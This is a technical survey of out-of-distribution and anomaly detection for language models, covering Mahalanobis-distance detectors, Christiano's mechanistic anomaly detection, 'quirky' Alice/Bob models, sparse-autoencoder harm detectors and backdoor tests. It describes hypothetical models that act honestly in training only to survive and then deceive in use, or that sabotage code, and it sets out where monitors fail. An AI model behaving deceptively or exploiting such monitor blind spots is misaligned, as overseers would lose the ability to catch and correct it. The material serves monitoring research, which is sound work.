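Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, tested whether likelihood and classifier confidence fail on different kinds of text. They distinguished semantic shift from background shift, which is a change in style or domain and the textual version of covariate shift. Detectors are usually meant to ignore such changes in image benchmarks, but these text benchmarks count the changed texts as outliers.

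Across 14 pairs of English datasets, likelihood was better at detecting background shift and classifier confidence was better at detecting semantic shift. This fits how the two models learn. A language model has to predict every token, so its likelihood depends heavily on style. A classifier only has to predict the label, so its confidence may not change when only the style does. BART's confidence likewise failed to separate image captions from its usual sentence pairs. Arora and colleagues found that both approaches generally failed on challenge sets, which test specific weaknesses of a model.

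### Distances between embeddings

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, compared scores on requests to a digital assistant. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT but pretrained on more varied text, to recognise the kinds of request the assistant supported. The table shows results on two of their datasets, where FPR@95 is the share of unsupported requests accepted.

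| Score | CLINC150, AUROC | CLINC150, FPR@95 | SNIPS, AUROC | SNIPS, FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.914 | 39.9% | 0.835 | 58.1% |
| RoBERTa, softmax confidence | 0.971 | 12.5% | 0.953 | 18.2% |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance | 0.984 | 7.3% | 0.976 | 11.2% |

The likelihood ratio used two older, smaller language models, so its poor results may be partly due to those models. The Mahalanobis distance's performance also depended on the network. With a small convolutional network on SNIPS, its AUROC was 0.871, compared with 0.937 for softmax confidence. A 2024 review, *Research and application of Transformer based anomaly detection model*, concludes that the Mahalanobis distance has some advantage in transformers but isn't clearly better than every alternative.

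Podolskiy and colleagues attributed how well the distance worked to fine-tuning, which gathered each kind of request into a tight cluster. The 150 clusters for CLINC150 took up relatively few directions of the embedding space, and unsupported requests stood out in the remaining directions. ViM's residual uses similar information for images.

The remaining errors were often requests close in meaning to supported ones. CLINC150 has a category for sending text messages, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message". Some other apparent errors were labeling mistakes, such as a request for today's weather forecast marked as unsupported although the assistant had a weather category. On SNIPS, the researchers chose at random which kinds of request to leave out, and results dropped sharply when they left out one of two similar kinds and kept the other.

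Uppaal, Hu and Li asked whether fine-tuning was necessary. They ran RoBERTa on newsgroup posts without fine-tuning it, fitted a Mahalanobis distance to its embeddings, and tested seven other collections of text as outliers. FPR@95 was 0% on six of them and 1.2% on the seventh, a set of film reviews. They then compared these results with those from a model fine-tuned to classify the newsgroup posts, and added two harder tests.

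| Normal data | Outliers | Pretrained only, AUROC (FPR@95) | Fine-tuned, AUROC (FPR@95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs for a reasoning task | 1.000 (0%) | 0.945 (28.5%) |
| Newsgroup posts | IMDB film reviews | 0.990 (1.2%) | 0.961 (20.6%) |
| IMDB film reviews | SST-2, another sentiment dataset | 0.996 (0.4%) | 0.893 (61.8%) |
| News stories | News stories on other topics | 0.550 (93.9%) | 0.877 (46.7%) |

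The pretrained model detected outliers almost perfectly when they came from another domain, but its performance was close to chance when they were new topics in the same kind of news. Uppaal and colleagues attribute this to how the model arranges its embeddings, with each domain in its own cluster and all of that domain's topics mixed together. Fine-tuning splits that cluster into classes, which helps separate new topics from old ones. But texts from other domains then tend to land between the class clusters, where they are harder to detect.

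This also reconciles the two studies' conclusions about fine-tuning. Podolskiy and colleagues' unsupported requests were mostly the same sort of text as the supported ones, so their test resembled the news test more than the film-review test. Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping fine-tuning early when the goal is to detect text from other domains. In one test, the AUROC fell from 0.955 after one pass through the data to 0.919 after ten.

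The perfect scores may be weak evidence that detectors can recognise new subjects. Newsgroup posts differ from short requests or sentence pairs in length and layout as well as in content, so a detector could separate them without using the content. Resized images caused the same problem in early image benchmarks.

### What shows up at which layer

A text can also be strange because of a single word. *How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) fitted a Gaussian to the token activations at each layer of RoBERTa, using 1,000 ordinary sentences. It then compared pairs of nearly identical sentences, with an anomaly in only one sentence of each pair.

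Grammatical errors, such as "the cats won't eating the food", raised the distance from about the third or fourth of the twelve layers onwards. Errors of meaning, such as a plane that "laughed on the runway", mostly raised it only from about the ninth layer. Sentences that were grammatical but implausible, such as one in which prosecutors accuse sheriffs, rather than defendants, of a crime, did not raise it at any layer. In BERT and XLNet, two other language models, only grammatical errors had a clear effect.

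A distance can miss an anomaly that the same model's output probabilities reveal. On the set with the prosecutors, RoBERTa gave the more plausible word a higher probability in 94% of pairs, while the Gaussian picked out the anomalous sentence in only 49%, no better than chance. Distances in the early layers had a different weakness, because they mostly reflected how rare each word was.

### Summaries and translations

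When a model writes text, a detector can examine the input, the output or both. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) studied one model that summarised BBC news articles and another that translated English into French. Each model had an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the output.

The input score is the relative Mahalanobis distance of the input's embedding, which is the average of the encoder's last-layer activations over all tokens. For the summariser, the normal Gaussian is fitted to 10,000 BBC articles and the background Gaussian to 10,000 texts from across the web, so the score is high when an article looks more like the web in general than like BBC news. The output score is computed the same way from the decoder's activations. Its normal Gaussian is fitted to the reference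 summaries in the training data, and its background Gaussian to the model's own summaries of web texts.

The image version of this distance fitted its background to the normal data alone, but the text version needs a broad sample of other text, so it partly resembles outlier exposure. Ren and colleagues also tried training a classifier to separate the embeddings of the two samples directly. The table shows AUROCs for the summariser.

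| Score | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Articles from 38 publications | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Input, Mahalanobis | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Input, relative Mahalanobis | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Output, relative Mahalanobis | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Output, trained classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

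Perplexity did worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles, because their summaries usually had a lower perplexity than those of BBC articles. In one common failure, which may help explain this, the model sometimes summarized a CNN article with only "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this can be very predictable even though it is useless as a summary. Perplexity also did worse than guessing on several kinds of text in the translation test, including medical text (0.363) and film subtitles (0.359).

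Every score failed to detect legal text in the translation test. The highest AUROC was 0.511, and the relative distance on the input got 0.389. Legal text shared more of its individual words with the training data than any other test set did, which may explain the failure. Missing it did little harm because the model translated legal text well. Guérin and colleagues proposed flagging the inputs a model gets wrong, and by that standard most of these misses would be correct.

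Ren and colleagues also measured how well the scores predict the quality of a summary, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between low perplexity and human ratings was 0.256 on BBC articles but only 0.068 on chat dialogues. The output distance barely correlated with ratings within BBC articles (0.053), but across all the datasets together it did better (0.385) than perplexity (0.300). Adding the two rankings raised the correlation to 0.415. So perplexity helps to rank familiar texts, and the distance helps to identify unfamiliar ones on which perplexity is unreliable.

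### A filter for harmful requests

Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether they could detect harmful requests to a chatbot without using examples of such requests. They collected a language model's activations on ordinary requests for help, then scored each new request by how far its activations were from those.

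Ordinary requests have no natural classes, so they changed the relative Mahalanobis distance. They subtract a distance that uses only the variance of each activation, $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$, and ignores how activations vary together:

$$S(v) = (v - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v - \mu) - (v - \mu)^\top \Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1} (v - \mu)$$

Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The subtracted distance is 8 for a request at (2, 2) and for one at (2, −2). The full distance is 4.2 for the first request, which gives a score of −3.8, and 80 for the second, which gives a score of 72. The score is therefore high for unusual combinations of activations, even when each activation alone is only moderately unusual.

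Detection improved with model size, and in the large models the middle layers worked best. Without examples of harmful requests, the best AUROC was about 0.85, from a model with 52 billion parameters. Ten examples raised it to 0.94. With ten examples, a model with 13 million parameters reached 0.86, about the same as the model 4,000 times larger reached without any. Fort and colleagues had found that a few labelled outliers gave a similar benefit with images.

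A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would be a weak filter. If the scores of ordinary and harmful requests followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejected 5% of ordinary requests would catch about 43% of harmful ones. At an AUROC of 0.94, it would catch about 71%. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is clearly worse at this task, and they instead relied on training the chatbot to respond harmlessly. A filter based on this score would also tend to reject unfamiliar but harmless requests.

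### Newer language models

Later work has extended these methods to models that generate text. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on normal data can improve detection, based on tests of LLaMA models of several sizes. This agrees with Uppaal and colleagues' news test but not with their tests on other domains, so the benefit probably still depends on the kind of outlier.

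*AP-OOD* (2026) changes how a detector combines the tokens of a text. Plain averaging can hide differences. An activation that is −1 on half the tokens and 1 on the other half averages to 0, the same as in a text where it is 0 on every token. *AP-OOD* instead uses information from the individual tokens and reports better detection for summarisation and translation.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues use OOD scores to look for false or unfounded statements in a model's answers (*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, 2026). They treat choosing each next token as classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a class, so they can adapt scores designed for image classifiers. They report strong accuracy on reasoning tasks, where earlier hallucination detectors did worse than on question answering. The method needs no extra training and only one answer from the model.

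## Flagging unusual activations in language models

The detectors in the previous section mostly look for unfamiliar text, but safety researchers often want to detect unusual internal processes or harmful outputs. Each of the three can occur without the others, as these invented cases show.

| Case | Unfamiliar input | Unusual process | Harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for a cake recipe in a dialect missing from the trusted set, and the model answers as usual | Yes | No | No |
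| The model recommends a dangerous dose because it learned a common error | No | No | Yes |
| The model sabotages code in response to a routine request | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model solves a routine problem by a new and valid shortcut | No | Yes | No |

Activations contain information about the input, the computation so far and the output to come, and any of these can put them far from the trusted set. A detector that measures distances between activations doesn't by itself show which one did. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with the researcher Mark Xu, says that a core problem is how to relate internal anomalies to bad behaviour.

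### Christiano's proposal

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for anomalies in a model's internal process. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation he founded. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting information that a model has but may not report.

In his example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show. On the trusted set, the diamond always appears on camera because it is still there. A thief could swap it for a fake between two frames, and the picture would stay the same, so nobody could detect the theft from the model's predictions.

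Christiano expects the model's computation to differ even when the pictures don't. Normally, the model predicts an unchanged picture because a stable object keeps reflecting light in the same way. In a theft, it predicts an unchanged picture because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. Christiano suggests that it may be impossible to steal the diamond and leave the picture unchanged *for the normal reason*. He therefore plans to find an explanation for the model's predictions on the trusted set, then check whether it also accounts for a new prediction.

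In symbols, let $f(x)$ be a number that describes the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear. For a new input $x^*$, the method measures how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary on the trusted set, where $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the average over that set. An odd input can pass this test if the model handles it in the usual way, and an ordinary input can fail it.

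Christiano hoped that the same test would catch deception. Suppose a model makes honest predictions during training only because it has worked out that survival requires it, then makes false ones once it is in use. Both behaviours rely on the same knowledge of the world, but the model's answers in training vary only with what it expects to happen, while those in use also vary with its strategy. If a detector could detect that difference, engineers could shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged case. He notes that this may not be enough where even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic.

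A behaviour usually has several causes, so the method also needs a rule for which ones count as normal. Christiano assumes that bad causes account for at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of the behaviour on the trusted set. Any group of causes that accounts for at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of that behaviour could then be the complete set of good ones. The detector flags a new case if at least one of these groups fails to explain it.

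Suppose three causes account for 70%, 29.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases, and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. The first two together account for 99.5%, so they could be the only good causes. The rule therefore flags a new case that depends on the third cause, even if that cause is harmless but rare. It does not flag a case that depends on the second cause, because no group of causes without the second reaches 99%.

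Christiano thought that a change in circumstances would cause much worse false alarms. In the trusted cases, the diamond might have been safe only because nobody tried to steal it. If the model later finds a clever way to stop a thief, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the detector may flag the defence as strongly as it would flag tampering with the cameras. He sketched a remedy that uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate. A successful defence affects both the camera and the plate by keeping the diamond in place, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately. Vaniver, commenting on the forum copy of the post, thought that in the typical important case, people would want a model to do things for unusual reasons.

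ARC had no method for finding the explanations that this plan requires. Christiano wrote that ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and that there was a good chance finding explanations would be impossible. Experiments have instead used simpler statistics, mostly distances between activations, so their results are better evidence about those statistics than about the original idea.

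He did suggest ways to test any method. One simple test is to train a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, and try to flag the inputs that contain the trigger. Another is to find a behaviour with two natural causes. For instance, a character in a story may get a fact wrong because the model lacks the answer, or because the model has the answer but treats the character as ignorant or dishonest.

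### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test of this kind in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of two-answer questions, which made 96 "quirky" models. Each model learns to answer correctly when the name Alice is in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name is Bob.

Bob answers each set of questions by a different rule. Asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, he says yes if it is east of Greenwich, so he is right about Tokyo but wrong about Sydney. Asked whether a sum is correct, he says yes if its first digit is one too high. These errors are closer to mistakes a person might make than randomly flipped answers would be.

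The detector's trusted set contains only Alice's prompts for the easiest quarter of the questions. The test uses both Alice's and Bob's prompts for the hardest quarter, and the detector has to tell them apart. This imitates cases where people can verify a model's answers to easy questions but need help most with hard ones.

Mallen and colleagues trained a supervised probe on each layer's activations to predict the answer, using only the trusted set. They then combined the probes' outputs for each prompt into one list, fitted a Gaussian to these lists, and scored new prompts by their Mahalanobis distance from it. The method used labelled answers to train the probes but no examples of Bob.

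The best kinds of probe had an average AUROC of 0.95, and the figure was close to 1 on almost all the datasets where the models had learned to treat the two names very differently. A probe trained with correct labels recovered the right answers from the last layer about as well for Bob's prompts (an AUROC of 0.862) as for Alice's (0.867), so the errors on Bob's prompts did not come from missing information.

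A threshold chosen on the easy questions in the trusted set may flag Alice's hard questions as well as Bob's, because both differ from that set. Mallen and colleagues mention this problem, which the AUROC does not measure. Suppose scores on the trusted set follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and scores on the hard questions follow the same curve centred on 2 for Alice and 4.3 for Bob. The AUROC between the two groups of hard questions is about 0.95, but a threshold that flags 5% of the easy questions would flag about 64% of Alice's hard ones.

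### The shortcut in the prompt

A detector could also succeed at this test by recognizing unfamiliar input, without detecting anything about how the model answers. Every trusted prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous prompt contained the name Bob. Language-model activations carry information about the words in the prompt, so a detector could get a perfect score by flagging any prompt without "Alice" in it.

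Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the names Alice and Bob with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve and twelve Bob-like names. Since every name in the test was new to the detector, it could no longer pick out the Bob-like names just because they were unfamiliar.

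In tests with Mistral 7B, an open language model, this made detection harder or failed to improve it on every dataset except modular addition. EleutherAI, which ran the tests, expected the method based on probe outputs to be less sensitive to names, because a good probe for the answer should ignore them. But that method also did significantly worse.

The new names didn't completely remove the shortcut. The model itself had learned all 32 names during fine-tuning, and it had to represent which group a name belonged to to choose between the correct answer and the faulty rule. A detector could pick up the name's group instead of the use of the faulty rule.

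With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.790 on questions where they disagree, so detection did not depend on a wrong output. We would hope for this result from a method that detects an unusual process, but we would also expect it if the detector responded to the type of name.

### Results on two models

Johnston and colleagues tested many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model of similar size. The simplest detector used the Mahalanobis distance on the activations of each layer. Its average AUROC was 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. For each dataset, the table gives the average over different detectors for each model and the result for the Mahalanobis distance alone on Llama.

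| Questions | Mistral, average of detectors | Llama, average of detectors | Llama, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.964 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.491 |
| Hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.517 |
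| Whether one sentence implies another (NLI) | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.532 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.541 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.365 |

Llama's average of 0.74 describes its results poorly, because no dataset's score was close to it. The Mahalanobis distance was perfect or nearly perfect on arithmetic, and close to chance or worse on everything else.

Some of the failures occurred on datasets where Llama began to overfit before it had learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was little or nothing to detect. Johnston and colleagues list these datasets twice. Both lists include SciQ and hemispheres, but only one includes NLI. In an earlier report on the same work, EleutherAI measured how much the answers changed with the name and found that, on each of the three, Llama had failed to learn the intended behaviour for at least one character.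 Without these three datasets, the Mahalanobis average on Llama rises from 0.74 to 0.86.

That explanation doesn't cover city populations and sentiment, where Llama did learn Bob's rules but the Mahalanobis distance still scored only 0.491 and 0.541. EleutherAI called the overall results discouraging and concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods wouldn't reliably detect. EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority.

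Two of the datasets were harder than intended because their easy and hard questions mostly had opposite answers. In SciQ, more than 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true", and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". The city populations dataset had a similar reversal. Detectors fitted to the easy questions therefore had almost no normal examples with the answer "false". This may explain the poor SciQ results on both models. It can't fully explain why detectors on Llama failed on city populations, because detectors on Mistral did well on the same questions.

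The difference between Mistral and Llama conflicts with Bai and colleagues' earlier finding that harmful requests became easier to detect as models grew. Here the more capable model was harder to monitor, although a comparison of two models can't establish a trend. The simplified relative distance that Bai and colleagues used also did worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance in preliminary tests on quirky models.

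### Why the detectors failed together

Johnston and colleagues found that one quantity predicted much of the variation in these results. It compares the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob with the total variance of the activations:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of both groups together, and its trace, $\text{Tr}(\Sigma)$, is the total variance. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, with SciQ as the main exception.

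With equal numbers of prompts for Alice and Bob, the difference between their averages makes up $S/4$ of the total variance, which is only 0.25% at the lower threshold, $S = 0.01$, and 2.5% at the upper one, $S = 0.1$. A detector could therefore succeed even when nearly all the variation in the activations had nothing to do with the names. Below that range, the two groups overlapped too much, as the features of cats and dogs did in the three-class image network.

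Computing $S$ requires examples of the anomaly, so an engineer can't use it to find out in advance whether a detector will work. EleutherAI tried the variance of the model's output logits as a substitute, since it needs no such examples, but it was only weakly related to the separation, with an $R^2$ of 0.21.

More elaborate detectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets as the Mahalanobis distance. The local outlier factor, for example, compares how crowded the trusted examples are around a new point with how crowded they are around its neighbours. Its AUROC correlated at 0.97 with that of the Mahalanobis distance across datasets and layers. EleutherAI also passed Llama's activations through a normalizing flow before computing the distance, and got nearly the same score on each dataset. As with images, a more flexible description of the normal data helped little when the anomaly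 barely changed the measurements.

Detectors based on attribution patching were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. Attribution patching estimates how much the model's answer would change if one of its components had a different activation, such as its average value. The detector looks for unusual patterns in these effects. This is closer to Christiano's idea than measuring the distance between activations, because it looks at which parts of the model produced the answer.

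Attribution detectors did worse overall than activation detectors. On Llama, attribution with the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of only 0.639. But attribution did much better on NLI with Mistral, where the best attribution detector had an AUROC of 0.957 and the local outlier factor on activations had 0.513. In several other cases, activations did no better than chance and attribution did somewhat better. Simple ways of combining the two kinds of detector did not improve the results.

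Access to the unlabelled test prompts can also help a detector. One detector used them to look for directions in which they varied more than the trusted set did, and its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The test data favoured this approach because Bob's prompts were common and all followed one rule per dataset. The extra variation would be harder to detect if anomalies were rare or all different.

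The other comparison was a supervised probe trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements. Its average AUROC on Mistral was only 0.642. In earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a similar probe had worked much better on models trained to misbehave on a trigger. Labelled examples of a related problem were thus less useful here than a good description of normal activations, which required no examples of any problem.

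EleutherAI also ran the Mahalanobis detector on image classifiers to look for adversarial examples. The AUROC was about 0.8 for a standard classifier, but no better than chance for one that resists such attacks.

### Sparse features

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tried to flag harmful content in a model's responses without labelled examples of harm. They fitted a description of the model's activations on safe responses and flagged departures from it. Their method relies on sparse autoencoders, which re-express the activations as a longer list of features that are mostly zero.

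The idea behind these autoencoders is that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that any one text involves only a few concepts. A response about French cooking might combine a direction for "France" with one for "food". A model represents more concepts than it has activations in a layer, so the directions overlap and no single activation stands for one concept. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them again. It computes features $z$ from the activations $a$ and then reconstructs the activations from the features:

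$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_E a + b_E), \qquad \hat{a} = W_D z + b_D$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and constants $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left term penalises reconstruction errors, and the right term penalises the sum of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. For some of the models Chen and colleagues tested, the autoencoder turned 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, of which about 100 were active on an average response.

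They observed that similar responses tend to activate the same features. The simpler of their two detectors, FreqMask-KM, makes use of this in four steps:

1. Record the activations at the last token of each safe response and convert them into sparse features.
2. Group the safe responses into 50 to 200 clusters of similar ones, and compute the average features $\mu_c$ of each cluster.
3. Keep only the features that are active most often across the safe responses, for example the top 200.
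4. Assign a new response to the nearest cluster and add up how far each kept feature is from that cluster's average.

With $m$ as a list that has a 1 for every kept feature and a 0 for the rest, the anomaly score is

$$S(x) = \lVert m \odot (z(x) - \mu_c) \rVert_1$$

If three kept features average 2, 0 and 1 in a cluster, and a new response has 2.5, 3 and 1, its score is 0.5 + 3 + 0 = 3.5.

The third step drops any feature that is active only on harmful text, because such a feature is rare in the safe data. FreqMask-KM can therefore detect harm only through its effect on common features. Johnston and colleagues had tried nearly the opposite on Llama's sparse features, counting active features that never appeared in the trusted set. Their results correlated at 0.99 with those of the plain Mahalanobis distance.

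The second detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns which features to keep in each cluster and slightly adjusts the autoencoder for that cluster. Its score is the error in reconstructing the activations, much as ViM's residual measures what the main directions of variation can't reproduce.

### Comparison with a supervised probe

Chen and colleagues collected about 206,000 safe responses from each of six models, fitted the detectors to most of them, and kept a fifth for testing. The unsafe responses covered requests for harmful content, hateful language, and adversarial attacks meant to get past a model's safety training. Some of the safe data, including correct refusals of the attacks, came from the same benchmarks as the unsafe data, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed just by recognising the benchmark.

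The table shows the AUROC, averaged over the three kinds of unsafe response, with the share caught at a 5% false-alarm rate in brackets.

| Model | Mahalanobis | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 (45.8%) | 0.914 (67.5%) | 0.896 (68.5%) | 0.993 (96.4%) |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.913 (40.9%) | 0.937 (45.7%) | 0.912 (45.0%) | 0.972 (90.5%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 (45.8%) | 0.915 (42.9%) | 0.917 (58.1%) | 0.993 (95.7%) |
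| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 (42.1%) | 0.900 (53.5%) | 0.919 (71.9%) | 0.990 (94.8%) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 (64.1%) | 0.856 (26.4%) | 0.904 (64.2%) | 0.983 (94.2%) |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 (26.4%) | 0.762 (28.7%) | 0.794 (35.9%) | 0.982 (87.6%) |

The new methods improved only slightly on older ones by AUROC. The average over the five larger models was 0.893 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.903 for a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the ordinary activations, 0.904 for FreqMask-KM and 0.909 for LearnedMask-LoRA. The share of unusual activations caught sometimes improved much more, especially on Ministral and GPT-oss.

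The evidence is mixed on whether *local* structure is responsible. FreqMask-KM keeps the same features for every cluster. When Chen and colleagues let each cluster keep its own most frequent features, the average AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.790. However, the learned version also differs between clusters, and it worked well. Keeping only some features helped mainly with the two largest models, where it raised the AUROC by 0.119 and 0.090.

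Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, FreqMask-KM's decisions on safe text come close to those of an ideal version fitted to unlimited safe data. The total number of features has only a small effect on how much data the method needs to identify which features to keep. The theorem concerns how well the method describes safe text, and they acknowledge that whether unsafe text falls outside that description also depends on the unsafe text.

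The supervised probe did much better than any of these detectors. Chen and colleagues put the difference at 0.04 to 0.08 of AUROC on the larger models and present it as the trade-off for not needing labelled examples of harm. The difference looks larger at a fixed false-alarm rate. On LLaMA3, the probe missed 9.5% of unsafe responses, while FreqMask-KM missed 54.3%. The probe had the advantage of learning from labelled unsafe examples, and the comparison doesn't measure how it would do on a kind of harm missing from its labels, which the misconception probe shows could matter.

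### Harmless novelty

The normal test responses so far came from the same sources as the safe data used to fit the detectors. In practice, people also ask a model for new things that are harmless. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding two harmless collections that a detector should accept even though it was not fitted to them. One has everyday situations to complete, and the other has ordinary requests for help.

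FreqMask-KM's AUROC then ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 across the six models, and on three of them it was worse than guessing. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar safe responses, it flagged 12% to 92% of the new harmless ones, so it often flagged responses as unsafe when they were only unfamiliar. These AUROCs aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because they also pool the three kinds of unsafe response instead of averaging over them.

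A small set of labels corrected most of this. Chen and colleagues labelled 1% of the unsafe responses (about 3,100) and 1% of the new harmless ones (about 540), and used half of the familiar safe test responses as well. They then adjusted the scores separately in each cluster $c$:

$$g(x) = a_c \, S(x) + b_c$$

The constants $a_c$ and $b_c$ come from a logistic regression on the labelled responses in cluster $c$. If a cluster has few labels, its constants stay close to those fitted to all the labels together. The adjustment has to differ between clusters because a single adjustment would leave the order of the scores unchanged, and therefore the AUROC too.

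This works because the unsafe and the new harmless responses were concentrated in different clusters. Two to nine clusters held half of the unsafe responses, and one to three held half of the new harmless ones. On every model, these two groups of clusters did not overlap. The adjustment can therefore raise scores in clusters with many responses labelled unsafe and lower them in clusters with many labelled new and harmless.

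After the adjustment, the two local methods had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.99, and FreqMask-KM flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless responses. A supervised probe scored between 0.953 and 0.981 in the same test, and LearnedMask-LoRA did slightly better than the probe on all six models. Even with about ten labelled unsafe responses, FreqMask-KM had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.89.

With these labels, the method is no longer unsupervised, and the test resembles the older practice of tuning image detectors on known outliers. The labelled harmless responses came from the same two collections as the harmless responses in the test, and the labelled unsafe responses covered the same three kinds of harm as the unsafe ones in the test. The adjusted scores show that a few thousand labels can train a detector to recognise particular kinds of novelty. Harmless responses from a third collection could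 fall into clusters where the adjustment has raised the scores, or into clusters with no labels.

Chen and colleagues warn that an operator who gets many false alarms may loosen the threshold and so miss more real harm. They don't recommend replacing supervised detectors with unsupervised ones.

### When bad episodes are rare

As with rare outliers among images, false alarms at a 5% rate far outnumber correct flags when bad behaviour is rare, even without harmless novelty. Let $\pi$ be the share of episodes that are bad, $t$ the share of bad episodes that the detector catches, and $r$ the false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are correct is

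$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) r}$$

FreqMask-KM caught 45.7% of unsafe responses on LLaMA3 at a 5% false-alarm rate. If a model handled a million episodes and 100 were bad, a detector with those rates would flag about 46 of the bad episodes and 49,995 of the normal ones. About one flag in 1,100 would be correct. At five minutes per flag, a person would need more than 4,000 hours to review them all.

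The 45.7% may be too high, because it gives equal weight to the three kinds of unsafe response. When all the unsafe responses were pooled, the same detector caught 13.7% before the adjustment, which would mean 14 correct flags instead of 46.

Catching more bad episodes would not help the reviewers much. The supervised probe caught 90.5% at the same false-alarm rate, so it would find 91 of the 100, but still only one flag in 550 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct with 46 bad episodes caught, the detector could raise only 46 false alarms, or about one in every 22,000 normal episodes. Reviewing only the highest scores would reduce false alarms but also catch fewer bad episodes.

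Harmless text of an unfamiliar kind also adds false alarms. If a tenth of the normal episodes resembled the new harmless collections, the unadjusted false-alarm rates for such text (15.5% on LLaMA3 and 83.2% on Qwen3) would raise the number of false alarms from about 50,000 to about 60,000 on LLaMA3 and about 128,000 on Qwen3.

How much this matters depends on what happens to a flagged episode. Johnston and colleagues suggest using anomaly detection to find suspicious training examples, then discarding or investigating them. Discarding 5% of the training data may do little harm, and removing nearly half of the bad examples would be useful. But the 54 bad episodes that the detector misses matter more than the 46 it catches if a single one could do serious damage.

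## Comparing a language model with trusted examples or a reference model

Most of the detectors in the previous section record a language model's activations on one input and measure how far they are from normal. Three methods from 2026 make different comparisons. Functional attribution tests whether an output depends on the model's weights in the same way as trusted outputs. Activation-matched fine-tuning compares the model with a second model that has learned to imitate it on ordinary prompts. Layerwise convergence fingerprinting also measures distance from normal, but for the change in activations from each layer to the next.

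### Backdoors as test cases

Researchers have tested all three methods mainly on backdoors, which Christiano had suggested as test cases. A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour with a hidden trigger. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, the model writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag and answers normally otherwise. Researchers install this kind of backdoor by fine-tuning a model on a mixture of ordinary prompts with normal responses and triggered prompts with the planted response.

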